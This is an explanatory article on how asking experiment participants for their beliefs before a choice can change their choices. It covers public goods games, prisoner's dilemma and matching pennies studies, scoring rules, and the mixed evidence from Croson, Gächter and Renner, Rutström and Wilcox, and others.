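# How asking people for their beliefs before a choice can change the choice

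## What is a belief question, and why might its timing matter?

Belief elicitation means asking participants in an experiment what they expect, usually what they expect another participant to do. Economists and psychologists use the answers to explain behaviour, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of the methods, gives the example of a person who proposes how to split money with a stranger, who may refuse. The person may make a generous offer out of kindness, or out of fear that the stranger would refuse a low one. Asking the person how likely the stranger is to refuse can help to separate these motives. The method assumes that answering the question doesn't change the choice, and that making the choice doesn't change the answer.

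### Two kinds of game

Take a player in a public goods game. Four people each receive 20 tokens and decide privately how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. Before this player decides, the experimenter asks how much she thinks the other three will give on average. She answers 12, say, and then chooses her own contribution. Her earnings are

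20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (total contributed by all four).

If all four give everything, the total is 80 and each earns 20 − 20 + 32 = 32. If all four keep everything, each earns 20. If one keeps everything while the other three give everything, the total is 60, so the keeper earns 20 + 24 = 44 and each giver earns 24. Each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it.

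Keeping everything is therefore a dominant strategy for a player who wants only to earn as much as possible, meaning that it earns the most whatever the others do. A best response is the choice that earns a player the most given a belief about what the others will do, and here it is the same for every belief. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for all four to keep everything. The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict with two players and two actions. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting is dominant, even though both players earn more when both cooperate than when both defect.

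The belief question therefore makes no difference to a purely selfish player's choice in either game, but many people are not purely selfish. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) ran the four-person game with 140 students in Zurich. In one part, each student filled in a table of how much he or she would give for every possible average contribution of the others, from 0 to 20. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% gave nothing in every case. In another part, the same students played ten rounds in groups that changed each round, and stated how much they believed the others would contribute. Contributions and beliefs both declined and were positively correlated in all six sessions.

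In other games, even a selfish player needs a belief about what the other player will do. Rutström and Wilcox (2008) used a lopsided form of matching pennies in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*. One player picks up or down and the other picks left or right. The first player earns 19 units for up and left, 1 unit for down and right, and otherwise nothing. The second player earns 1 unit when the first earns nothing, and nothing otherwise. Each unit was worth 20 cents, so the large prize was $3.80. If the first player thinks the chance of left is *b*, up earns 19*b* on average and down earns 1 − *b*, so up is the best response whenever *b* is above one in twenty. Neither player has a dominant strategy, because each player's best choice depends on what the other does.

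### Paying for an honest answer

Some experimenters simply ask people for their beliefs, while others pay them for accuracy. Fischbacher and Gächter paid a little for an exact guess and less for a near miss. They kept the sums small to discourage hedging, which means guessing or choosing so that the payment for one offsets a bad result from the other. When the question asks for a probability, such as the chance that an opponent will cooperate, experimenters often use a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment based on the stated probability and what then happens.

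The quadratic scoring rule is the most common. In the form that Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, gives, a player who reports a probability *q* earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *q*² dollars if it does not. Let *p* be the probability she really holds. Her expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it lowers her average payment unless *q* = *p*. If she thinks the chance is 0.7, she earns 79 cents on average by reporting 0.7, 75 cents by reporting 0.5 and 70 cents by reporting 1. The squares matter because a simpler rule that paid *q* dollars if the event happened and 1 − *q* if it did not would earn her an average of 58 cents for reporting 0.7 and 70 cents for reporting 1.

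The proof covers people who maximise expected money. A person who dislikes risk has a reason to shade her report towards one half, because a report of 0.5 pays 75 cents whatever happens. Schlag and colleagues found that where methods produce different stated beliefs, the differences tend to be in the direction expected from risk aversion. Small stakes weaken this incentive, and Rutström and Wilcox paid at most 10 cents per answer. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, his current advice to experimenters, Healy prefers a list of choices between "$10 if your opponent cooperates" and "$10 with probability *p*%", where *p* rises from row to row. The row where a participant switches from the first option to the second gives her belief.

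### Latent beliefs and stated beliefs

Even when a payment rule rewards honesty, a participant may not have a ready-made number to report. Rutström and Wilcox distinguish the latent belief, the unobserved expectation that guides a choice, from the stated belief, the answer a participant gives. Much of the thinking behind a choice may be unconscious. A player may feel only an inclination towards the move "up". If she is asked for a probability, she has to work out from that inclination what she expected, so her answer is an estimate of her own latent belief, and perhaps a poor one. An outsider can also estimate that belief from the opponent's past moves, and in Rutström and Wilcox's experiment such inferred beliefs could predict play better than the stated ones.

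They also point out that researchers who use stated beliefs to explain choices assume that people base their choices on beliefs. Some people may instead repeat whatever paid well last time, or pick the largest number on the screen. Asking such a person for a belief could create the belief it was meant to measure. Hoffmann (2016), in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, concludes that if asking alters beliefs, every stated belief is an altered one, so no direct question can recover the belief the person would have held unasked.

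### How a question could matter

Standard game theory leaves no room for an elicitation effect, that is, for any difference in behaviour caused by asking. Players in the theory already hold beliefs and respond to them, so writing one down changes nothing. Real participants may differ, and Rachel Croson's experiments of 1999 and 2000, in which people cooperated less when they also answered belief questions, are an early reason to think so. The question and the choice could affect each other by several routes:

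- *Deliberation*: the question makes the player think about the others' situation, and she chooses differently as a result.
- *Choice alignment*: having stated a belief, the player shifts her choice so that it fits.
- *Ex-post rationalisation*: having made a choice, the player shifts the belief she reports so that it justifies the choice.
- *Payment incentives*: money for an accurate belief gives the player a reason to choose or report something that she otherwise would not.
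- *Reminders of norms*: thinking about what other people do brings to mind what one ought to do, a possibility that Hua (2025), in *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design*, set out to test on selfish and dishonest choices.

One of Hoffmann's games shows how deliberation could work. The first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row, the second to the player who picks the column.

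| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 55, 79 | 84, 52 |
| Bottom | 31, 46 | 72, 93 |

The column player's largest possible payoff, 93, is at the bottom right, so she may well choose right if she looks only at her own payoffs. But the row player earns more from top than from bottom in either column. A column player who is asked how likely the row player is to choose bottom may notice this for the first time. She then expects top, and her best response is left, which earns her 79 instead of 52.

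Rutström and Wilcox suspect that a belief question changes play only when a person's first impulse and her considered judgement disagree, which may happen when one cell of the payoff table contains a 19 and the others a 1 or a 0. The direction of the change can also vary. Schlag and colleagues observe that understanding a public goods game better may lead a selfish player to give less and an altruistic player to give more, so an average effect near zero could hide two opposite effects.

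### Why a correlation is not enough

If an experimenter finds that people who expect high contributions also give a lot, that does not show that the expectation produced the giving. Suppose three players each state a belief of 12 tokens and each give 12. Anna expected 12 all along and likes to match what others do, so she would have given 12 without the question. Ben would have given 5, but after predicting 12 he felt that he could hardly give less. Carla decided on 12 out of habit and, when asked, reported a belief that made her contribution look sensible. The data would look the same for all three. *Biases in Beliefs* (Bauer and Wolff, 2018) points out that a choice that fits a belief may come from someone who formed the belief and responded to it, or from someone who chose first and then made up a belief to match.

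Another complication is the consensus effect, the tendency to expect others to choose as one does oneself. Unlike ex-post rationalisation, it involves no wish to justify anything. A generous person may take her own generosity as a guide to what people are like. The consensus effect alone can produce a strong correlation between beliefs and contributions, even if no one's contribution depends on a belief.

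Fischbacher and Gächter's contribution tables partly address this difficulty, because they record how each person would respond to any given average without asking what that person expects. The tables predicted contributions, but stated beliefs had additional predictive power, which Fischbacher and Gächter took as a sign that the tables understate conditional cooperation. They may be right, but ex-post rationalisation or a consensus effect would produce the same pattern. Everyone in the ten-round part answered the belief questions, so there was no comparison group that hadn't been asked.

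### Five moments to ask

Experimenters can solve this problem by varying when they ask for beliefs and randomly assigning people to the different versions. They have five options, which differ in the influences they allow.

| When the belief question comes | Can it affect the choice? | Can the choice affect the stated belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | There is no stated belief |
| Before the choice | Yes | Only if the player has already made up her mind |
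| On the same screen as the choice | Yes | Yes |
| After the choice, with warning | Yes, through anticipation | Yes |
| After the choice, as a surprise | No, in a one-shot game | Yes |

The last row is the most useful. In a one-shot game, which people play only once, a player who does not know that a question is coming cannot react to it, so she chooses as she would if nobody asked. Comparing "before" with "surprise after" therefore estimates the same effect on choices as comparing "before" with "never". The surprise version also produces a stated belief for every participant, although participants state their beliefs after they have already chosen.

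Hoffmann used this logic with 20 different games. One group gave choices and beliefs on the same screen. The other group knew from the start that the session had a second part, but learned that it consisted of belief questions only after making all 20 choices, without learning the results. If a belief question had followed each game, only the first would have been a surprise. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, likewise note that people learn what to expect in experiments with repeated choices and several belief questions. They also consider it misleading to stay silent about a later payment if the design depends on participants believing that they can maximise their earnings by treating the choice in isolation, and the payment makes that belief false.

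If participants know the belief question is coming, asking it after the choice is a much weaker control for its effect on choices. A player who knows that she will have to predict the others' contributions may think about them before she decides, just as she would if the question came first. An experimenter who compares participants asked before the choice with participants warned of the question but asked afterwards may then find no difference in choices, even though the question changed the choices of both groups.

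## Does asking first make people less cooperative?

Rachel Croson's *Thinking Like a Game Theorist* (2000) contains the best-known evidence that a belief question can lower cooperation. In her first experiment, groups of four played two ten-period public goods games. A player earned 2 cents for each token she kept, while each token she contributed paid 1 cent to all four players, including her. Contributing a token therefore cost her 1 cent but raised the group's earnings from 2 cents to 4. Six groups only chose how much to contribute, while players in six other groups also guessed how much the rest of their group would give. A perfect guess earned 50 cents, and the payment fell in proportion to the error.

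In the first period, the players who only chose gave 13.96 tokens on average. Those who also guessed gave 8.92, or 36% less. Nobody had yet seen what anyone else gave, so this gap can't come from a few selfish members causing the rest of their groups to give less. Players who weren't asked to guess gave nothing in 27.5% of their decisions, compared with 56.5% for those who were. By the end the gap had almost closed, with average giving at 2.67 tokens without the guessing question and 1.96 with it.

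In the first period, the average player who wasn't asked to guess would have earned about 14 cents more by giving nothing. A perfect guess was worth 50 cents, so a player could gain more from predicting well than from choosing selfishly. This incentive alone might have made people think harder about the other players.

Croson's second experiment removed the payment for guessing. People played a prisoner's dilemma once, and half of them also guessed their partner's move. In the symmetric version, where both players face the same payoffs, 31 of the 40 people who didn't guess cooperated (77.5%), compared with 22 of the 40 who did (55%).

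### How firm are these differences?

In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, nine fewer people cooperated when they were asked for their beliefs first. Croson used one-tailed tests, which here look only for a fall in cooperation. On her counts, Fisher's exact test (a cautious test suited to small samples) gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.029. If the question had no effect, chance would produce a fall at least this large about 3 times in 100. A two-tailed test, which also allows for rises of the same size, gives 0.058, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The less cautious chi-squared test gives 0.033 two-tailed. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 2 to 43 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a trivial effect to a very large one.

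A one-tailed test is reasonable if an effect in the other direction would be absurd. But asking first could plausibly make people more cooperative, because a player who comes to see how much her tokens help the others may give more.

In each arm of the public goods experiment, 24 people in six groups made 480 decisions. After the first period, players react to others in their group, so a careful comparison of whole sessions uses the six group averages from each arm. For the usual rank test to reach 0.05 two-tailed, groups that weren't asked for their beliefs have to give more in at least 31 of the 36 possible pairings with groups that were. The first-period gap is better evidence because each of the 24 people in an arm is still a separate observation.

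### Thinking like a game theorist

Croson's preferred explanation, reflected in her title, is that asking people for their beliefs makes them think like game theorists. A game theorist looking at a prisoner's dilemma asks what the other player will do and then works out the best reply. Someone who hasn't taken these steps may see only that both players do well if both cooperate. The belief question makes her predict the other player's choice, and she can then easily work out that defecting earns her more whatever she predicts.

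This explanation covers two possible changes in the player's thinking. She may notice that keeping her tokens pays best whatever the others do. Or she may notice that this is true for the others too, expect them to give less, and give less herself because she doesn't want to be the only one giving. The first would change a selfish player's choice, and the second a conditional cooperator's. We can't tell the two apart from Croson's averages, because nobody knows what the players who weren't asked expected.

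The second experiment weakens the explanation that paying people for accurate guesses makes them less cooperative, because cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma even though nobody was paid for accuracy. Two other explanations remain. Participants may have taken the question as a hint that the experimenter wanted them to treat the game as a contest. Or some may have guessed that their partner would defect and then defected to be consistent with that guess, although they would have cooperated if they hadn't been asked. Such choice alignment could lower cooperation without anyone understanding the game better.

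Evidence from other tasks is split. Hoffmann found that people chose dominated actions less often when they also stated their beliefs, which fits Croson's account. A dominated action earns less than some alternative whatever the others do. But Erev, Bornstein and Wallsten (1993), in *The Negative Effect of Probability Assessments on Decision Quality*, found that asking people for probabilities drew their attention away from the size of the payoffs, and that they then did worse at maximising their expected earnings. Asking for beliefs may therefore not reliably make people reason as a game theorist would.

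In *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, a survey of the field, Schotter and Trevino (2013) offer a milder version of Croson's account. They think asking for beliefs speeds up learning that would have happened anyway, much as higher stakes might. Players who aren't asked start out generous and learn over several periods that they earn more by keeping tokens, while those who are asked see this from the start. The near-equal contributions at the end of Croson's experiment fit this explanation. Schotter and Trevino conclude that the effect may be harmless or even useful, because it gets players sooner to the stable behaviour that the experimenter presumably wants to study.

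A shrinking gap isn't enough to support this reading, because contributions can't fall below zero. Two declining averages must get closer once both are near the bottom, whether or not anyone has learned anything. The gap in zero contributions also suggests that any catching up was slow, since 29 percentage points over twenty periods is too large a difference to come from the first few. And the argument helps only experimenters who care about where play settles. For someone who wants to know how generous people are towards strangers they meet once, the first period is what matters, and Croson found a large difference there.

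### No effect, and the opposite effect

Wilcox and Feltovich (2000), in a comment on Croson's paper that shares its main title, *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, reported a similar public goods experiment in which asking for beliefs did not lower contributions. They considered whether small differences between the two designs could explain the different results, but found no explanation "completely satisfying". Guerra and Zizzo (2004), in *Trust Responsiveness and Beliefs*, also found that asking for beliefs had no effect in a trust experiment.

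Gächter and Renner (2010) ran a larger test in *The Effects of (Incentivized) Belief Elicitation in Public Goods Experiments*, in which 204 people played in groups of four for ten periods. In some groups, people only chose their contributions. In others, they also estimated what the rest of the group would give, but were not paid for their estimates. In a third set of groups, they earned money for accurate estimates. Including both unpaid and paid estimates let Gächter and Renner separate the effect of asking from the effect of paying.

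Unpaid questions had no detectable effect on contributions (p = 0.88). Paid questions raised contributions, mainly after the fifth period (p = 0.051 over all ten periods). Paying also made the estimates more accurate. The evidence for this rise in contributions is no stronger than Croson's evidence for a fall in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With three arms there are three possible comparisons, so a low p-value is more likely to arise by chance. An effect concentrated in the second half of the game is also more convincing if someone predicted it.

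Gächter and Renner put the belief question on the same screen as the contribution, so their experiment compares asking with not asking and does not show whether asking before the choice differs from asking after it. The comparison of contributions between arms is still sound because some groups were never asked. However, ex-post rationalisation and the consensus effect could both strengthen the link between a player's estimate and her own contribution.

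| Experiment | Comparison | Cooperation with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Croson, public goods game | Paid guesses against none | Lower: 8.92 tokens against 13.96 in the first period |
| Croson, prisoner's dilemma | Unpaid guesses against none | Lower: 55% against 77.5% |
| Wilcox and Feltovich, public goods game | Beliefs asked against not asked | No significant difference |
| Gächter and Renner, public goods game | Unpaid estimates against none | No significant difference |
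| Gächter and Renner, public goods game | Paid estimates against none | Higher, mainly after period 5 |

### What could explain the conflict?

Payment is the only candidate explanation that an experiment has tested directly. Gächter and Renner varied it while keeping the game the same, and only the paid question was associated with a change in giving. But payment doesn't explain why their results differ from Croson's. She found lower contributions with a paid question and lower cooperation with an unpaid one, while they found higher contributions with a paid question and no change with an unpaid one. A difference between paid and unpaid questions also doesn't show that people were acting to earn the money. Payment may make them think harder, which is how Pęski and Stewart are inclined to interpret its effect in Rutström and Wilcox's matching pennies experiment.

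More accurate beliefs could raise giving in later periods through conditional cooperation. Suppose each member of a group gives what she expects the others to give, but always expects one token less than they gave in the previous period. If they start at 12 tokens, they give 7 in the sixth period and 3 in the tenth. If payment makes them more careful and halves their error, they give 9.5 in the sixth period and 7.5 in the tenth. The difference is half a token in the second period and grows by half a token each period. This would match the timing in Gächter and Renner's data, but it requires people to be too pessimistic without payment. If they were too optimistic, more accurate beliefs would lower giving.

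The same data don't fit the learning account well. If the question only helped people learn sooner that they earn more by keeping tokens, the groups that were asked should give less early on, and the gap with the other groups should then close. Gächter and Renner's paid groups instead gave more, and the gap widened.

The designs also differ in the return on a contributed token, the size of the groups and the method of asking, and Schotter and Trevino say these differences make it hard to tell what caused the conflicting results. In Croson's game, a player who contributed a token got back half of what it would have been worth if she had kept it. With a lower return, a player loses more by giving, so thinking the game through could give her a stronger reason to stop contributing. In a larger group with the same return, each token does more good in total, so the same thinking might make a generous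 player give more. The method of asking could matter because a player who guesses one partner's move has two possible answers, while a player who estimates several people's contributions has to imagine a range of behaviour. None of these experiments varied the return or the group size as well as whether players were asked for their beliefs, so these explanations remain untested.

The participants may also have differed between studies. Thinking harder can make selfish players less cooperative and altruistic players more cooperative, so the effect of asking could depend on how many of each are in the sample. To check this, an experimenter would have to find out each person's type, for instance with the contribution tables that Fischbacher and Gächter used, before randomly deciding whom to ask. Wilcox and Feltovich suggested that the causes may be "highly idiosyncratic to particular games",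 and perhaps even to particular experimenters and groups of participants. That explanation may be true, but it is hard to test because almost any set of results would fit it.

Rutström and Wilcox offer two explanations for the mixed record. The first is that a belief question matters only when impulse and considered judgement disagree. For public goods games, this would mean that the two disagreed among Croson's participants but agreed among Wilcox and Feltovich's, although the games were similar. Neither experiment measured impulses. The second explanation is that some experiments were too small to detect an effect. The same underlying effect can produce a significant result in one small experiment and an insignificant one in another, which could explain why Croson's result differs from Wilcox and Feltovich's without any difference in design. Sample size is a weaker explanation for the result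 in Gächter and Renner's paid groups, where the estimate is in the opposite direction, although with a p-value of 0.051 that result could also be due to chance.

### Pooling the public goods experiments

A meta-analysis can partly make up for small samples by combining the results of many studies. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, screened 349 studies and kept 27, covering 711 groups. She measured each group's efficiency, which in a linear public goods game equals the share of its tokens that the group contributes, because every contributed token adds the same amount to the group's total earnings. She then used a weighted regression to estimate how efficiency varied with the design of the experiment.

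Groups contributed significantly less (at the 5% level) when the experimenter asked for beliefs about the others before the session or period began. Contributions were also lower when participants had unequal endowments or had played before. They were higher when tokens returned more to each member, participants could communicate, groups stayed together, the instructions framed giving positively, or the participants were children. The result for experienced players is consistent with Schotter and Trevino's account, in which the question substitutes for experience.

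Zelmer's result supports Croson's side, but it is weaker evidence than 711 groups might suggest. Croson compared groups that played the same game with and without the question. Across Zelmer's 27 studies, those that asked for beliefs may also have differed in their instructions, participants or length of game, and a regression can adjust only for recorded differences. Experimenters usually ask a whole set of groups or none of them, so groups from one study are not independent evidence about the effect of asking. Zelmer also tested many design features at once, and even if none of them mattered, tests at the 5% level would flag about one in twenty. Her analysis came out seven years before Gächter and Renner's results, so it leaves out the groups in which paid questions were associated with higher giving.

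## Does asking first change play when people try to outguess each other?

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so each has a reason to predict the other's choice even without being asked. Asking for beliefs first might therefore change play less than in a public goods game, where a player can choose without thinking about the others. Two well-known studies report little or no effect of asking in games where the best choice depends on what the opponent does.

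### Two studies that reported no effect

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002), New York University students played this game 60 times with the same partner. The row player's points come first, and each point was worth 5 cents.

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

The two payoffs always add up to 8, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. The row player wants the colours to match and the column player wants them to differ. Green is the row player's best response whenever she thinks her opponent is more than 40% likely to choose green. In the Nash equilibrium, each player chooses green 40% of the time.

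Before every choice, 28 students stated the probability that their opponent would pick each colour, and they earned up to 10 cents a round under a quadratic scoring rule. Another 26 students played the same game without stating probabilities. Comparing the two groups can reveal an overall effect of asking, but it can't separate a deliberation effect from choice alignment.

Nyarko and Schotter mainly tested whether players who were asked for their beliefs used their opponents' past moves differently from players who were not asked. One simple way to use past moves is fictitious play, in which a player expects the opponent to choose each colour as often as before. Choices were best responses to fictitious-play beliefs 59% of the time among players who were not asked and 55% among those who were. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but they considered it too small to matter.

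Nyarko and Schotter also fitted two statistical models of choice and tested whether each model's coefficients were the same in both groups. The test gave p = 0.063 for the model with fictitious-play beliefs and p = 0.0145 for a model that could give recent moves more or less weight than older ones. At the 5% level, only the second result rejects equality, but their text says that only the first does. They concluded that "on balance" asking for beliefs did not significantly change how people chose, and Rutström and Wilcox cite the study as one without a significant effect.

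Two of these p-values are below 0.05, so the experiment is weaker evidence for "no effect" than its reputation suggests. But it isn't good evidence for an effect either, because the p-values are probably too low. The model tests pool 3,240 choices made by only 27 pairs, and the choices within a pair depend on each other.

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) found that asking people for their beliefs first had mostly insignificant effects on their later choices. People played 14 different two-player games once each, with three actions per player. An earlier report on the project, *Stated Second and First Order Beliefs and Decisions in Normal-Form Games* (2001), describes three tasks: choosing an action, stating a belief about the opponent's choice, and stating a belief about what the opponent believed. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker varied the order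 of the tasks between groups so they could compare choices made before and after the belief questions. If the people who chose first knew that belief questions were coming, the comparison would understate the effect of asking.

More surprisingly, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that people failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half the games. Someone who picked one of the three actions at random would fail in two thirds of them. People also seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they stated beliefs than when they chose. Asking for beliefs first had mostly insignificant effects on choices, which suggests that people often didn't use what they had just noticed about those incentives.

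### A game with one large prize

Rutström and Wilcox designed their experiment to have a good chance of detecting an effect. They used a lopsided form of matching pennies in which the row player wins 19 units when the row player plays up and the column player plays left. No other outcome pays either player more than 1 unit. In equilibrium, the column player plays left one time in twenty and the row player plays up half the time.

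Rutström and Wilcox chose a prize of 19 after simulating the experiment with 40 pairs and 36 periods. In half the simulated data, players formed beliefs from their opponent's past moves and responded to those beliefs. In the other half, players had no beliefs and repeated moves that had paid well. Rutström and Wilcox then counted how often a standard test could tell the two kinds of player apart. With a prize of 19, the test detected the difference in the row players' last 12 periods in 85% of simulations. With a prize of 2, it did so in 11%. With a prize of 1, which is ordinary matching pennies, it did so in 5%, the same as the test's false-alarm rate. In a nearly symmetric game, then, people could change how they decide without noticeably changing how often they make each move. Rutström and Wilcox suggest this as one reason why Nyarko and Schotter, whose payoffs were much less unequal,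 found no clear effect.

In Rutström and Wilcox's experiment, each pair of players stayed together for 36 periods. Forty pairs played without being asked about their beliefs. In another 46 pairs, players guessed their opponent's move before each choice, without payment for the guesses. In the remaining 46 pairs, players stated how likely the opponent was to make a given move, on a scale from "0 in 10" to "10 in 10", with a small payment for accuracy. Rutström and Wilcox expected the paid question to have the larger effect because it demanded more thought and interrupted play for longer.

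During the first 12 periods, row players who answered the paid question chose "up" at a different rate from those who answered no question. Rutström and Wilcox report two tests of this difference, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.055. The two groups also differed in how much their rate changed between the first 12 and the last 12 periods (p = 0.027 in both tests). Their rates didn't differ significantly in the last 12 periods or over the whole session. Row players who made unpaid guesses didn't differ significantly from those who answered no question, and column players didn't differ between groups on any measure.

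These p-values are close to 0.05, and with four measures, three pairs of arms and two roles to compare, some low values would turn up by chance. But Rutström and Wilcox had planned the experiment around the row players and had said where they expected the biggest contrast, so chance is a less convincing explanation. Their simulations had also shown that little could be learned about row players from the average over all 36 periods, so the lack of a difference in that average is unsurprising.

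### What the question changed

To find out what lay behind the difference, Rutström and Wilcox estimated what row players believed from the moves they had seen. In their model, a player begins with some belief that her opponent will play left. The model treats this starting belief like a number of periods of earlier experience, and that number is its strength. After each period she adds the new observation and gives all the older ones slightly less weight, so that

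belief in left = (weighted count of left moves) ÷ (weighted count of all moves).

If this belief is *b*, up earns 19*b* − (1 − *b*) units more than down on average. The chance that she plays up depends on this advantage:

probability of up = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ × advantage)).

The number λ measures how sensitive she is to expected earnings. If it is zero, she chooses at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks the better move. In the full model, players can also look ahead to the opponent's reactions, and their beliefs can depend on the previous period's outcome. Neither feature differed significantly between the arms.

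| Row players' estimates | No question | Unpaid guess | Paid probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief that the opponent will play left | 89% | 62% | 45% |
| Opponents who did play left in the first period | 40% | 22% | 35% |
| Strength of the starting belief, in periods | 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Average sensitivity to expected earnings (λ) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Row players who weren't asked a question played as if they were very confident at the start that their opponent would play left, but they gave up that belief almost at once. If the opponent plays right in the first period, their estimated belief in left drops from 89% to 21%, leaving aside the adjustment for the previous outcome. For players who answered the paid question, it drops only from 45% to 37%. The players who answered the question began much closer to the truth, and the others took about twenty periods to get as close.

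The starting beliefs and their strengths differed significantly between these two arms (p = 0.032 for both together), but the individual estimates are rough. The standard error is 29 percentage points for the 89% and 3.8 for the 5.4 periods.

For a player who looks only at the current period, up is the best response to both starting beliefs. Its advantage in expected earnings is 16.8 units at 89% and 7.9 at 45%. A player who always chose the move with the higher expected earnings would therefore start with up under either belief. The difference in beliefs affects first choices only because real players are more likely to make the better move when its advantage is larger.

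Rutström and Wilcox estimated the 89% from choices, so it may not reflect a belief. A player who was simply drawn to the 19 would also play up a lot at first. In that case, the paid question may have created a belief where there was none. The higher sensitivity and the model's better fit in the paid arm are both consistent with this, because they suggest that play there depended more on beliefs.

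The paid question differed from the unpaid guess in both payment and the detail of the answer, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The result for the unpaid guess also doesn't generalise to other games. In Croson's prisoner's dilemma, players asked for the same kind of guess cooperated less.

### Another test with unequal payoffs

Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, ran an independent test with similar games. The row player earned *X* points if the two players chose up and left, and 20 points if they chose down and right. The column player earned 20 points for either of the other two combinations. *X* took six values between 1 and 80. Each point gave a 1% chance of winning $10.

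In the first stage, 110 students made 20 choices before hearing anything about beliefs. In the second, they made 40 more, and before each one they stated how likely an opponent from the first stage was to choose a particular move. Friedman and Ward gave no feedback, so nobody could learn from results. Another 54 students played both stages without belief questions, which shows whether practice alone changes play.

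Column players chose much the same way in both stages. Row players' choices changed significantly once they had to state beliefs, and they became less likely to go for their largest prize. In the group that wasn't asked for beliefs, neither role's choices changed significantly.

Friedman and Ward's best guess is that the question made row players think more strategically. A row player who gives no thought to the opponent's motives goes for the largest prize. If she thinks further, she may realise that the opponent will expect this and avoid the cell with the prize, which makes her other move more attractive. Column players may have changed less because the row player's temptation was obvious to them from the start.

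The comparison group had only 27 row players, against 54 in the main group, so a change of the same size would have been harder to detect there. A direct test of whether one group changed more than the other would be stronger evidence than a significant change in only one. Even so, the result makes it less likely that Rutström and Wilcox's finding was due to chance.

It also weakens another explanation of their finding. Their column players may have cared too little to react to the question, because they could win only 20 cents a period while row players could win $3.80. In Friedman and Ward's experiment, only the row players changed their play, even though column players always had a chance to win 20 points and row players couldn't win more than that in four of the six games.

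### When stated beliefs are a poor guide to choices

Nyarko and Schotter's players chose the best response to their stated belief about 75% of the time. Best responses to beliefs calculated from the opponent's past moves, either by fictitious play or from the last move alone, matched about 55% of choices, barely more than the 50% expected from random play. These results made stated beliefs look like the better measure of players' underlying beliefs.

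Rutström and Wilcox found the opposite. Among row players who answered the paid question, the average correlation between a player's belief that her opponent would play left and her choice of up was 0.21 for stated beliefs, 0.27 for beliefs inferred from past moves, and 0.29 for inferred beliefs that also took account of the previous period's outcome. Only the last was convincingly better than stated beliefs, and even then the p-values from the three tests ranged from 0.026 to 0.097.

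The comparison favors inferred beliefs, because Rutström and Wilcox estimated the starting belief and its strength from the same choices they then used to test the inferred beliefs. This advantage is probably too small to account for the result. The best inferred beliefs improved the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 18 units across the 46 players, whereas three extra parameters that explained nothing would typically add one or two. The coarse answer scale does not seem to be responsible either. When Rutström and Wilcox rounded Nyarko and Schotter's stated beliefs to the nearest tenth, those beliefs predicted choices as well as before.

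Another possibility is that beliefs are unstable. Friedman and Ward asked each person about the same game five times, and each person's highest and lowest answers differed by 23 percentage points on average, although nobody had learned anything new in between. Some of this variation could be careless reporting, but when a person's stated belief changed, her choices tended to change with it, so her underlying belief was probably changing too. Row players' beliefs varied more than column players', and row players chose the best response to their stated belief 64% of the time, compared with 85% for column players. In Friedman and Ward's model, unstable beliefs explained as much of the randomness in people's choices as errors in acting on those beliefs did.

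In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli describe how such instability could arise. Someone betting on a football match may put her team's chances at 60% while talking to a colleague and at 33% on the way home, when she remembers that a top scorer is injured. In their model, a person has a range of possible beliefs and draws one each time she needs a belief. If the range is wide, she may report one belief to the experimenter and base her choice on a quite different one.

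Wolff and Folli tested this with 55 people who repeatedly chose one of four labelled boxes and won €7 if they avoided the box that an earlier participant had picked. Before choosing, people saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. Wolff and Folli expected more information to make choices fit beliefs better, but people chose the best response to their beliefs around 68% of the time however much they saw. They developed the model only after seeing this result. The model can explain it because information that contradicts a person's belief can make her less certain, while information that agrees makes her more certain, and the two effects cancelled out. Their later experiments are better evidence because they had the model's predictions before running them. In one, people stated a belief and then stated it again after a seven-second pause with no new information. Their answers often changed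 in the cases where the model predicted a change.

If this account is right, a belief question could have an effect that comparing average choices would miss. Suppose a player has two actions, A and B, and 70% of the beliefs she might draw favour A. If she draws one belief to answer the question and another to choose, her choice fits her stated belief only when both draws favour the same action, which happens with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If she remembers her stated belief and acts on it, her choice always fits. She chooses A 70% of the time in both cases, so the question would not change average play, but it would make beliefs look like a much better guide to choices than they normally are.

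The figures Wolff and Folli give for Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment fit this idea. People chose the best response to their stated beliefs 52% of the time in general and 59% of the time when they stated their beliefs first. A deliberation effect could also produce this difference.

Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel's *Online Appendix for Beliefs in Repeated Games* lists best-response rates from eight earlier studies and notes that the rates tend to be lower when people play a game only once or get no feedback. The raw rates aren't fully comparable because the number of actions differs between studies. A rate of 60% is poor with two actions but fairly good with four.

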